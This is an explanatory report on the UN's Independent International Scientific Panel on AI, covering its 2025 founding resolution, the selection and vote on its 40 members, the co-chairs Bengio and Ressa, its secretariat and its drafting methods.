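# The first meeting of the UN scientific panel on AI: leadership, working methods, priorities and timetable

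## Why the UN created the Panel and how its 40 members were chosen

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a United Nations group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel has no power to regulate, and no government has to act on its findings. Its members read the existing research and report on it once a year to governments, many of which lack the staff to judge that research.

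### From an advisory body to a resolution

The idea for the Panel dates to 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, according to Lennon (2026) in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*, written for the UN's news service. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

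*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, based its case for a scientific panel partly on which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G20's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, including most of Africa but no Western states, had joined none. The report also argued that companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than anyone outside, and that they benefit when policymakers cannot tell hype from fact.

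They therefore recommended a panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts, set up at first for three to five years. The panel would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. They also wanted a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could discuss the findings.

The obvious model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Its members are governments. Volunteer scientists write its assessments of published climate research, government delegates approve the summary line by line, and a full cycle of reports takes roughly five to seven years. The Advisory Body drew inspiration from the IPCC but advised against directly copying it or any other existing body. The Panel's members, by contrast, are individuals. It must produce a report every year, and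 the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

Governments took up both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, they committed to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They still had to negotiate who would sit on the panel and who would choose them.

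Costa Rica and Spain led those negotiations. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists the steps from a consultation on 17 January 2025, through a first draft in March, to a fourth revision on 17 July. The method of appointing members changed considerably during this process. Under the draft of 15 May, a 20-person Independent Appointment Committee would have chosen the members, with states nominating and electing half the committee and the Secretary-General appointing the rest, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy. By August, the committee had been dropped. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a list of people and the General Assembly would appoint them, so governments would have a vote on the scientists.

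Negotiators also argued over what the Dialogue should produce. One draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The next draft provided for a negotiated declaration, and the final text only for consultations on "common understandings". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who now co-chairs the Panel, told the Assembly in June 2026 that independence had also been contentious. She attributed this to the experience of developing countries, which depend on AI systems that they did not build and cannot inspect. Her remarks are in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

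The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of 134 developing countries), said the group had shown flexibility but had not given up its core demands, above all help with building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The UN press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes both statements but no American statement on the resolution.

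### What resolution 79/325 requires

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is a four-page resolution with twelve numbered paragraphs. Its preamble limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Panel therefore has no mandate to examine the weaponization of AI, although Guterres said he hoped it would help to clarify what was happening there when a reporter asked him about AI in the war in Gaza (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

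Paragraph 1 establishes the Panel within the United Nations, with 40 members from a range of disciplines and a balanced spread of regions. They serve for three years and in their personal capacity, meaning as individuals and not as representatives of a government, employer or institution. Five clauses then set out what they do:

- (a) They issue evidence-based assessments that synthesize and analyse *existing* research, so the Panel has no duty to run studies of its own. The assessments take the form of one summary report a year, with thematic briefs (shorter papers on single issues) where members think them necessary. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", that is, useful to governments without telling them which policy to adopt.
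- (b) They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- (c) They set up working groups as needed. They may also consult outside experts, informally.
- (d) The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to what governments think of the work. Governments get a hearing here, and nothing in the clause lets them approve or amend a report.
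- (e) The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue.

Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose any conflict of interest before appointment and throughout their service. They must also commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, which should rule out well-known people who plan to contribute only their names.

Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General must publish an open call with criteria and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. Selection is based on outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. The Secretary-General must take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees, though it is unclear what that means in practice. No more than two members may share a nationality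 or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the yearly meeting where the Panel's report is supposed to reach its audience. It lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to compare approaches to AI. It cannot make or enforce rules. The UN scheduled the first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. At the press conference recorded in UN Transcripts' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Assembly's President, Annalena Baerbock, thanked the Dialogue's two co-chairs for almost a year of work. The Assembly's President appoints these co-chairs, who have no role in leading the Panel.

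The closing paragraphs require the Secretary-General to staff both bodies "within existing resources". They also allow donors to contribute if their contributions are public, and allow the Assembly to decide in its 2027 review of the Compact whether to continue the arrangement.

The resolution provides for less than the Advisory Body's plan did. It omits the quarterly digests and a steering committee that would have drawn up the research agenda, and the Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice. More surprisingly, the resolution includes little on method. It has no rules for how the 40 members should settle a scientific disagreement or who checks their drafts, so they would have to work that out themselves.

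### From 2,600 applicants to a list of 40

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants for the unpaid posts filled in a form and sent a CV of at most three pages, in English. The fields listed in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ranged from machine learning, robotics and AI safety to applications in medicine, farming and transport, as well as ethics and international law.

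More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an "independent review" in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The reviewers may well have been independent of governments and companies, but they were part of the UN, and the same three organizations now provide the Panel's support staff. The UN's public account of the process, in its United Nations FAQ, lists the selection criteria but includes no shortlist, scores, or explanation of how the reviewers weighed expertise against geography when the two conflicted.

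Guterres sent the list of 40 to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Eight days later the Assembly voted.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States requested a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

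Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and was concerned about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

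The worry about regulation applies poorly to the Panel, whose reports are not allowed to recommend a policy. It applies slightly better to the Dialogue, though negotiators had already reduced the outcome there to "common understandings". No wording in the resolution would satisfy a government that thinks the UN should stay out of AI altogether. The complaint about transparency is the strongest, because the criteria and the names were public but the UN's account did not include the reasoning that connected them.

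Ukraine's representative supported the Panel, and Ukraine had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but he had "serious reservations" about one expert, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. He said that Neznamov had close ties to Russian institutions and was managing a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes a narrower role, listing Neznamov as managing director for "Human-Centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to a single name could only abstain or vote against all 40.

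The other speakers mostly told the new members what they hoped for. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" and asked that the Panel's methods and reports reflect countries at different stages of development. Iran's representative said developing countries must be heard and be able to benefit from impartial scientific guidance. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), backed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

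The UK's representative made the most practical statement. He said trust in the Panel would depend on its independence, its rigour and its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. He urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures, which the resolution had not specified.

### Who the members are

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its members are of 37 nationalities, by a count of the list in its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that the resolution allows, and the other 34 countries have one each.

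The members are sorted below into the UN's five regional groups. The Western group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. The group sizes come from the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

| Regional group | Panel members | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| African | 8 | 54 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
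| Eastern European | 3 | 23 |

The West still has the largest share of seats, and by a wide margin when counted per country. But 22 of the 40 seats went to Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, which include nearly all of the 118 countries missing from the earlier initiatives.

Nationality is also a loose guide to where members work. Six members who are not listed as Americans hold posts at US universities. They include Hoda Heidari of Iran, who is at Carnegie Mellon, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, who are both at Princeton, which puts it at the limit of two members per affiliation. ETH Zurich also has two, although no member is Swiss. This breaks no rule, and a scientist abroad may know the situation at home very well, but the 37 countries on the list do not correspond to 37 national research communities.

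Most members are computer scientists. The exceptions include a philosopher of technology (Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium), a specialist in children's rights online (Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom), a physicist who studies space radiation (Melahat Bilge Demirköz of Türkiye), a former chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund (Leslie Teo), a physician by training (Bilal Mateen of Pakistan) and Ressa. Several members work for technology companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

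In her June briefing, Ressa described the Panel as "40 people from 33 countries across 5 continents", according to UN Transcripts, but the UN's web page of members lists 37 nationalities. The list of nominees in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also gives 37. That list dates from before the appointment, so a later change in membership cannot explain the gap. Ressa may have been thinking of the old Advisory Body, which had 39 members from 33 countries. Or the number may be a transcription software error, since the same transcript misspells the first name of Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, as "Joshua" and at one point gives the Panel 42 members. Neither explanation has been confirmed, but the published lists all agree, so 37 is the better figure.

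## What was decided on 3 March 2026 and what was left for later

The Panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, by video, 19 days after the General Assembly appointed them. They heard a speech from Guterres and elected two co-chairs, Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The election is the only decision that public sources firmly date to that day. Other decisions now associated with the Panel's start, such as its seven working groups and its plan for a preliminary report, either came later or have no public date.

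### A virtual meeting, partly in New York

Guterres named five guests in his opening remarks, which the UN published as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. One was Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy on digital and emerging technologies, who coordinates the secretariat, the UN staff who support the Panel. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, and Khaled el-Enany, the head of UNESCO, also took part because their organizations supply some of that staff. The other two were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue. Guterres said they "will join us today", which is evidence only that they planned to attend.

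The UN's heading for the speech refers to a "virtual first meeting", but some accounts place the meeting in New York. These include a Philippine newspaper's partial reprint of the speech, *AI panel races against time* (2026), and the photo caption above *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article by Tony Oweke. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for the Group of 77 and China.

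The Panel's members most likely joined the meeting on screen from wherever they were, while UN officials sat together in New York. In the original caption to UN Photo's *Secretary-General Attends First Meeting of Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the word "(Virtual)" follows the name of the meeting. The picture shows Guterres at a table with Gill and two other senior UN officials, Courtenay Rattray and Guy Ryder. A second UN Photo picture shows the same four people, and neither caption names a member of the Panel. *Putting humans at the centre*, a story by Lennon and Mohamed (2026) for the UN's news service, still described the Panel in April as preparing for its first in-person gathering.

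### Four tasks for the months ahead

Most of the speech was about why the Panel exists. Guterres recalled that only two leaders besides him raised AI at the opening of the General Assembly in 2017. He said that no country, company or field of research could now see the full picture alone. He called the Panel's mandate "intentionally broad", running from the most advanced systems to effects that people already feel, but did not mention that the resolution excludes military AI. He also distinguished the Panel's scientific role from the policy-oriented work of the earlier Advisory Body.

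The practical part was a single sentence about what the members would do "in the span of a few months". They would:

- establish their working methods;
- set priorities;
- form focused working groups;
- deliver a substantive, evidence-based assessment, which would inform the Global Dialogue in July.

The members did not complete these tasks that day. Guterres referred to them in the future tense throughout. He could not have made these decisions for the members, because resolution 79/325 leaves the working groups and the content of the reports to them.

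His spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said at the daily press briefing that the Panel would work on its methods and its assessment in the coming months, according to Citizen Portal's *UN scientific AI panel names Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co‑chairs* (2026). This machine-made summary of the briefing has at least two mistakes: it dates the briefing to a Wednesday and refers to Dujarric as "she". It's a weak source on its own, but on this point it matches the speech.

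The members had to devise their working methods almost from scratch. Oweke contrasts the AI Panel with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, where an assembly of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. He writes that governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the AI Panel, so they passed a vague resolution out of political expediency. The 40 members, many of them strangers to each other, were unlikely to fill that gap in one video call. In April they were still discussing a question as basic as what would happen if one member rejected part of the report so strongly that it held up the whole thing. Bengio described that discussion to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts.

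### The one decision made that day

The best source for the election is the United Nations FAQ on the Panel, which gives the date, the names of the two co-chairs and their election by the 40 members. UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026), a report on the meeting, identifies Ressa as one of two co-chairs in its last line but leaves out Bengio. The copy republished by Global Issues doesn't mention the election and describes Ressa only as one of the 40 experts. UN News probably added Ressa's role as co-chair after it first published the story.

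News of the co-chairs' election was out the same day. The UN's video listing for 3 March, United Nations' *Iran, Sudan, Palestine and other topics* (2026), includes the Panel among the subjects of Dujarric's noon briefing. If he announced the co-chairs there, as the machine-generated summary indicates, the members had finished voting by around midday in New York.

The UN General Assembly set no deadline or voting procedure for the election. The UN's accounts of the day include no list of candidates or vote count. They also do not show whether the members held a ballot or agreed on two names without a vote, or whether all 40 were on the call.

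It is also unclear whether the guests stayed for the election. This matters because Guterres had just told the members that they were independent of every government and of the UN itself, and his guests included two serving diplomats and the heads of two UN agencies. The guests had no vote, and there is no sign that any of them tried to influence the result.

### What the UN has published about the meeting

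The public record of the meeting consists of the speech, the photographs, the UN News story, the press briefing and the later FAQ entry. Neither the UN nor the Panel appears to have published minutes, an agenda or a communiqué.

Members' own accounts don't supply the missing details. The most detailed is the briefing of 19 June, at which Ressa and Bengio spoke to the General Assembly and took questions for nearly three hours. They talked about their appointment in February, their retreat in Madrid in April and their weekly meetings, but neither described the meeting of 3 March, according to UN Transcripts.

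The UK had called in February for the Panel to publish its procedures, and at the same briefing it asked the co-chairs whether they would publish their methodology. The co-chairs did not answer that question, though they answered others about how the Panel works.

It is reasonable for the Panel to withhold minutes to keep its deliberations private, but this doesn't justify withholding a short list of decisions and dates, which wouldn't reveal who argued for what. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel strictly limits who can see its meetings and documents, as a safeguard against interference. Scientists may also speak more freely if their employers and governments can't read what they said.

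Oweke thinks the Panel's standing with governments depends partly on this kind of openness about how it decides its procedures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, made a related complaint a week after the report came out. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they argued that the report left open how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

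### Dating the other decisions

The table gives the earliest date that public sources support for each main decision about how the Panel is organized. Most of the later dates depend on what Bengio recalled at the June briefing and on an imperfect automatic transcript.

| Decision | Earliest supported date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Election of Ressa and Bengio as co-chairs | 3 March 2026 | United Nations FAQ |
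| Vice-chairs | No known decision; none listed in the report of 1 July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Seven working groups | No exact date; probably by the Madrid retreat in April 2026 | UN Transcripts |
| Editorial group for urgent drafting decisions | April 2026, from the Madrid retreat | UN Transcripts |
| Sign-off rule, which lets a member record dissent but not block the report | April 2026 at the earliest | UN Transcripts |
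| First report to be "preliminary", with a full annual report in 2027 | No exact date; public by 19 June 2026 | UN Transcripts |

The lists of members in the preliminary report and on the United Nations website identify two co-chairs but no vice-chairs. The resolution allows up to three vice-chairs, so having none breaks no rule. The Panel may have decided that it didn't need any, or it may never have got round to choosing them.

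The working groups probably existed by the time of the Madrid retreat, because Bengio said that the editorial group that came out of it had at least one volunteer from each of them. He also said that the whole Panel chose the seven themes and that members then ranked the groups they wanted to join. That process seems to have taken more than one meeting, but it could have started on 3 March.

Bengio told the Assembly it was clear "from the beginning" that the first report could not be comprehensive. His remark suggests that the shortage of time was recognized early, but it is not evidence that the panel decided at its first meeting to call the report preliminary.

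The FAQ suggests that the decision to make the July 2026 report preliminary came after 3 March. The UN must have written or updated the FAQ after that date, because it names the co-chairs, yet it still lists an "inaugural annual report" for July. This is modest evidence, because UN staff may have failed to correct an old line. The older description was still in use at the June briefing, where the representatives of Ethiopia and the Holy See called the July report the Panel's first annual report after Bengio had explained that it was preliminary.

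### Reports that went too far

Some coverage stayed close to what happened. For example, Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* covers the speech and does not attribute any decisions to the members.

CADE's headline, *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence*, is less precise. The article covers the first meeting and also reports no decisions, but a reader could easily conclude from the headline that the Panel was created on 3 March 2026 rather than in August 2025. "Launch" is a fair word if it refers to the start of meetings rather than the Panel's creation.

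*UN Secretary-General Urges Global Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nepalese news site Ratopati, contains a more serious error. It reports that Guterres called on the Panel to establish clear global policies, safety standards and accountability frameworks. His published remarks contain no such request, and the Panel could not have carried it out because its reports may not prescribe policy.

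The mistake may come from a passage in which Guterres said the Panel's work would help decision-makers move from shared facts to "workable solutions", including effective guardrails. He was describing what governments and others might do with the science. He used the word "standard" only once in the speech, when he told the members that their first report would set the standard for what followed.

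## Who leads the Panel and who supports it

The Panel's 40 members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may also elect up to three vice-chairs. The UN General Assembly told them to take geographical and gender balance into account but set no quota for either. It gave governments and the Secretary-General no part in the election.

This rule seems to have caused little trouble in the negotiations, unlike the method of appointing members. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) and the United Nations draft of 17 July already contain it in almost the final wording.

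The resolution doesn't define "developed" or "developing", which could cause a dispute over a candidate from a country such as Singapore, which is rich but belongs to the Group of 77. Bengio and Ressa avoid this problem because Canada is in the G7 group of wealthy democracies and the Philippines is in the Group of 77. The co-chairs are also a man and a woman, from two of the UN's five regional groups.

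### A computer scientist and a journalist

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. According to his biography on the United Nations website, he is the world's most cited computer scientist.

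Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and teaches at Columbia University. She focuses on how online platforms affect public life and is not an AI researcher. She has experienced those effects herself. According to UN Transcripts, she told the General Assembly that she used to get an average of 90 hate messages an hour, followed by legal cases.

They divide questions roughly along these lines. In June, Bengio answered questions about cyberattacks, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the possibility that AI will design its own successors. Ressa took those about languages, children's safety and the Panel's independence. This division makes sense, but whether people can keep control of advanced AI is one of the Panel's most disputed subjects, and governments hear about it mainly from Bengio, who has warned about it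 for years.

Some critics think his views have shaped the preliminary report. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the report's definition of AI reflects his concern with extreme risk and displaces human accountability. This is hard to show from the definition alone. It describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and the next sentence closely follows the standard definition of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

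The Umeå researchers, Tucker and colleagues, make the point more carefully. They ask why the report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and note that these topics match the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt anyone's integrity, but they want the Panel to explain how it ranked its topics, so that readers can tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgement or just who happened to be on the Panel.

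The eight main findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI support this only in part. Two are close to Bengio's work: that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the means to measure them, and that AI agents change the task of governance. A third is that AI can erode "the shared reality", a phrase Ressa uses in her speeches. The other five are about the concentration of AI in a few firms, inequality between countries, the conditions that make AI useful, and human rights.

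### No vice-chairs and no fixed term

The United Nations list of members still included no vice-chairs in September 2026, and there is no public record of an election for the posts.

Neither of the Panel's two leaders comes from Africa, Eastern Europe, or Latin America and the Caribbean, which together have 15 of the 40 members. With three vice-chairs, the Panel would have five leaders, enough for one from each UN regional group.

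It also leaves more work for two people. Oweke points out that the "bureaus" of the UN's climate and biodiversity panels mainly administer their rules, while the AI Panel's leaders also have to work out its rules. Volunteers have taken on some of the work by facilitating the working groups and serving in the editorial group.

The resolution sets no term for co-chairs and no procedure for replacing one who resigns. Co-chairs can serve only while they are members, and the members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, on a page for the UN's information centre in Washington. The United Nations FAQ refers to Bengio and Ressa as the "first" co-chairs, so others may follow, but it gives no date for a new election. The members may have agreed on a shorter term without publishing it.

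The European Union was more specific about its own scientific panel on AI, which supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the chair and vice-chair serve for the same term as the panel, renewable once. Any replacement goes through the same procedure as the original choice. The rules also limit the panel's independence somewhat, since its members only recommend a chair and the Commission appoints one.

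### What the co-chairs do

The only task the resolution assigns specifically to the co-chairs is to update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. They did this for the first time on 19 June 2026. Governments asked far more questions than the co-chairs could answer in one sitting, so the Assembly's President invited written questions, and the EU promised a more detailed list.

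That day, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include concrete recommendations. Bengio, one of the co-chairs, replied that the Panel does not make recommendations because it would quickly become politicized if it did. Later in the session, China still said it hoped the report's recommendations would be practical and actionable.

The Panel as a whole is responsible for presenting the annual report at the Global Dialogue, but the co-chairs usually speak for it in public. At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July, Guterres introduced it in New York and then left, saying he did so out of respect for the Panel's independence. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, then took over by video, according to the United Nations transcript.

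The UN says their role inside the Panel is to "facilitate". They ran the retreat in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings before the report came out. Neither the resolution nor the FAQ gives them a casting vote or a final say over the text.

The co-chairs speak for a panel of 40 people, which is harder than chairing its meetings because the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point in it. They can safely repeat the text, but interviews and press releases tend to call for stronger statements. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes both of them from the official release. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is fairly close to the report, which finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. Ressa said that on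 the present trajectory "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises". The report is more cautious, finding that economic gains and their fair distribution "are not automatic".

Both co-chairs know about this problem and sometimes distinguish their Panel role from their personal views. At the launch, Ressa said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she suggested taking the issue to citizens if governments failed to act. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the Panel, but argued that the Panel itself must keep evidence separate from preferences because mixing them distorts the truth. This position is reasonable, but it relies on listeners to notice which role a co-chair is speaking in, and even the speakers can lose track in a live exchange. In June, for example, Ressa told the Assembly that policy was its job, then said a few sentences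 later, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

### The overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it, and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw it. Like the Panel, it was modeled on the IPCC. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that more than 70 experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024, including 32 nominated by the participating countries and organizations. A second full edition came out in February 2026, the same month the General Assembly appointed him to the Panel.

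At the June briefing, the UK asked how the Panel would define its scope and avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa answered as the Assembly's President was closing the meeting. She said the report, which "Yoshua chaired", was a very significant source of scientific knowledge and consensus. She added that the Panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks and would cite it.

That explains how the Panel used the Safety Report, but not what each will cover in future. On duplication in general, the United Nations FAQ says that the Panel is the first global scientific body devoted to AI alone and that it works continuously, "unlike one-off reports". The term "one-off" does not fit the Safety Report well, since it is already in its second edition.

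There are better reasons to have both the Panel and the Safety Report. The Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. The Panel also has to cover opportunities, including those from narrow systems that do one job in a clinic or on a farm. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, which may matter a lot to governments that had no part in the Safety Report.

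The overlap saved the Panel time it badly needed. Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote their report in about a month and a half. They could start from an existing review of the research on risk, and one of their co-chairs had already led a large international group in similar work.

This overlap means that neither report is a fully independent check on the other. A government that reads in both that current safeguards are inadequate may take this as two independent findings, even though the Panel partly relied on the Safety Report and the same scientist had a leading role in each. An error in the Safety Report could also pass into the Panel's report. These risks are limited because the Panel's report lists 386 references (some of them repeated) and Ressa said that any member could challenge its language.

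Bengio also has a natural interest in the reputation of a source that his colleagues have to judge. Scientists who write assessments often cite their own work, and the usual remedy is to have someone else review those passages. The Panel has not published a rule on this.

### The secretariat and the dispute over where it sits

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for the Panel from across the UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead. It did not choose an office to provide that support. In practice, Gill's office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), coordinates the secretariat, with some staff from ITU and UNESCO.

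Oweke writes that governments had not wanted ODET to have this role. In his account, UN bodies with overlapping AI mandates compete for shrinking donor funds and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at each other's expense. Some also give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore preferred, he writes, to draw on the wider working group and limit the UN to administration and logistics.

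This is one negotiator's recollection. The resolution is consistent with it because it names the working group and not ODET, though it does not rule ODET out.

The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat:

| UN body | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| ODET, including Gill | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| United Nations University | 3 | Editing and drafting support |
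| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

ODET has by far the largest group, though it makes up under half of the total, and none of its staff are listed under drafting. The three people who helped with the text work for the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm. According to a note under the list, they report to the Panel on substance and to the university on administrative matters, "to ensure scientific independence".

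Tucker and colleagues call for a clear firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because ODET has a policy mandate of its own. An office that promotes particular UN policies on AI could benefit if the Panel's findings supported them. The critics are not hostile to the Panel itself, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that proposed it.

The UN states in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Under these rules, an official could not strike out a sentence, but staff could still influence the findings less visibly, such as by preparing a first draft or deciding which papers reach busy members before a meeting. The FAQ also allows for "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is broader than the administrative role that Oweke describes.

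The arrangement with the university already partly separates the drafting from ODET. But the same note requires the drafting staff to share what they produce as part of the secretariat, so ODET may see the text while the members are still working on it.

None of this is evidence that UN staff changed a finding, and no member has publicly complained that they did. But outsiders have little information with which to judge. Ressa told the Assembly in June that the people who support the Panel have "clear and limited roles". Later in the session the UK asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting, and neither co-chair answered.

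## How the Panel drafts and settles disagreement

Resolution 79/325 left the Panel's members to decide how to choose what goes into a report, and they worked out a method in spring 2026. They drafted in seven small groups, whose work every member could follow. In the final sign-off, any member could register disagreement, but none could block the text. Almost everything known about this method comes from the two co-chairs' remarks to the General Assembly on 19 June.

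### The missing rules of procedure

The gap comes from a disagreement between governments. Developing countries wanted at least a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, according to Oweke, who negotiated for them. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution did not create a body like the assembly of member states that writes the IPCC's rules, and it did not give anyone else the job of writing the Panel's rules.

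Oweke assumes that the co-chairs and vice-chairs are responsible for this. The UN General Assembly's text doesn't settle the question, but it does let the Panel as a whole set up working groups, and Bengio said the members made the main procedural choices together.

The Panel appears to have published no rules of procedure. The United Nations FAQ covers conflicts of interest and the role of the secretariat, but not how members reach a decision. The preliminary report's two-paragraph note on process gives the number of meetings but doesn't explain how members came to agree. The Panel may have unpublished written rules.

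Other expert bodies on AI are more open about how they make decisions. Under a European Commission regulation, the EU's scientific panel must adopt rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members and review them at least every two years. The rules have to cover voting, including the "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. However, the EU panel's secretariat has to propose the rules and agree to them, an arrangement that would suit the UN's Panel badly.

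Bengio's other large project, the *International AI Safety Report*, has also published the principles and procedures under which an international expert panel advises him. They are on the UK government's page for the report. The AI Panel could publish something similar without revealing who said what in a meeting.

### Seven groups and one text

Bengio described the drafting method to the General Assembly, according to UN Transcripts. After the whole Panel chose the seven themes, members ranked them and joined the group where they thought their expertise would be most useful. If each member joined one group, the groups averaged five or six people. The Panel has not published the groups' membership.

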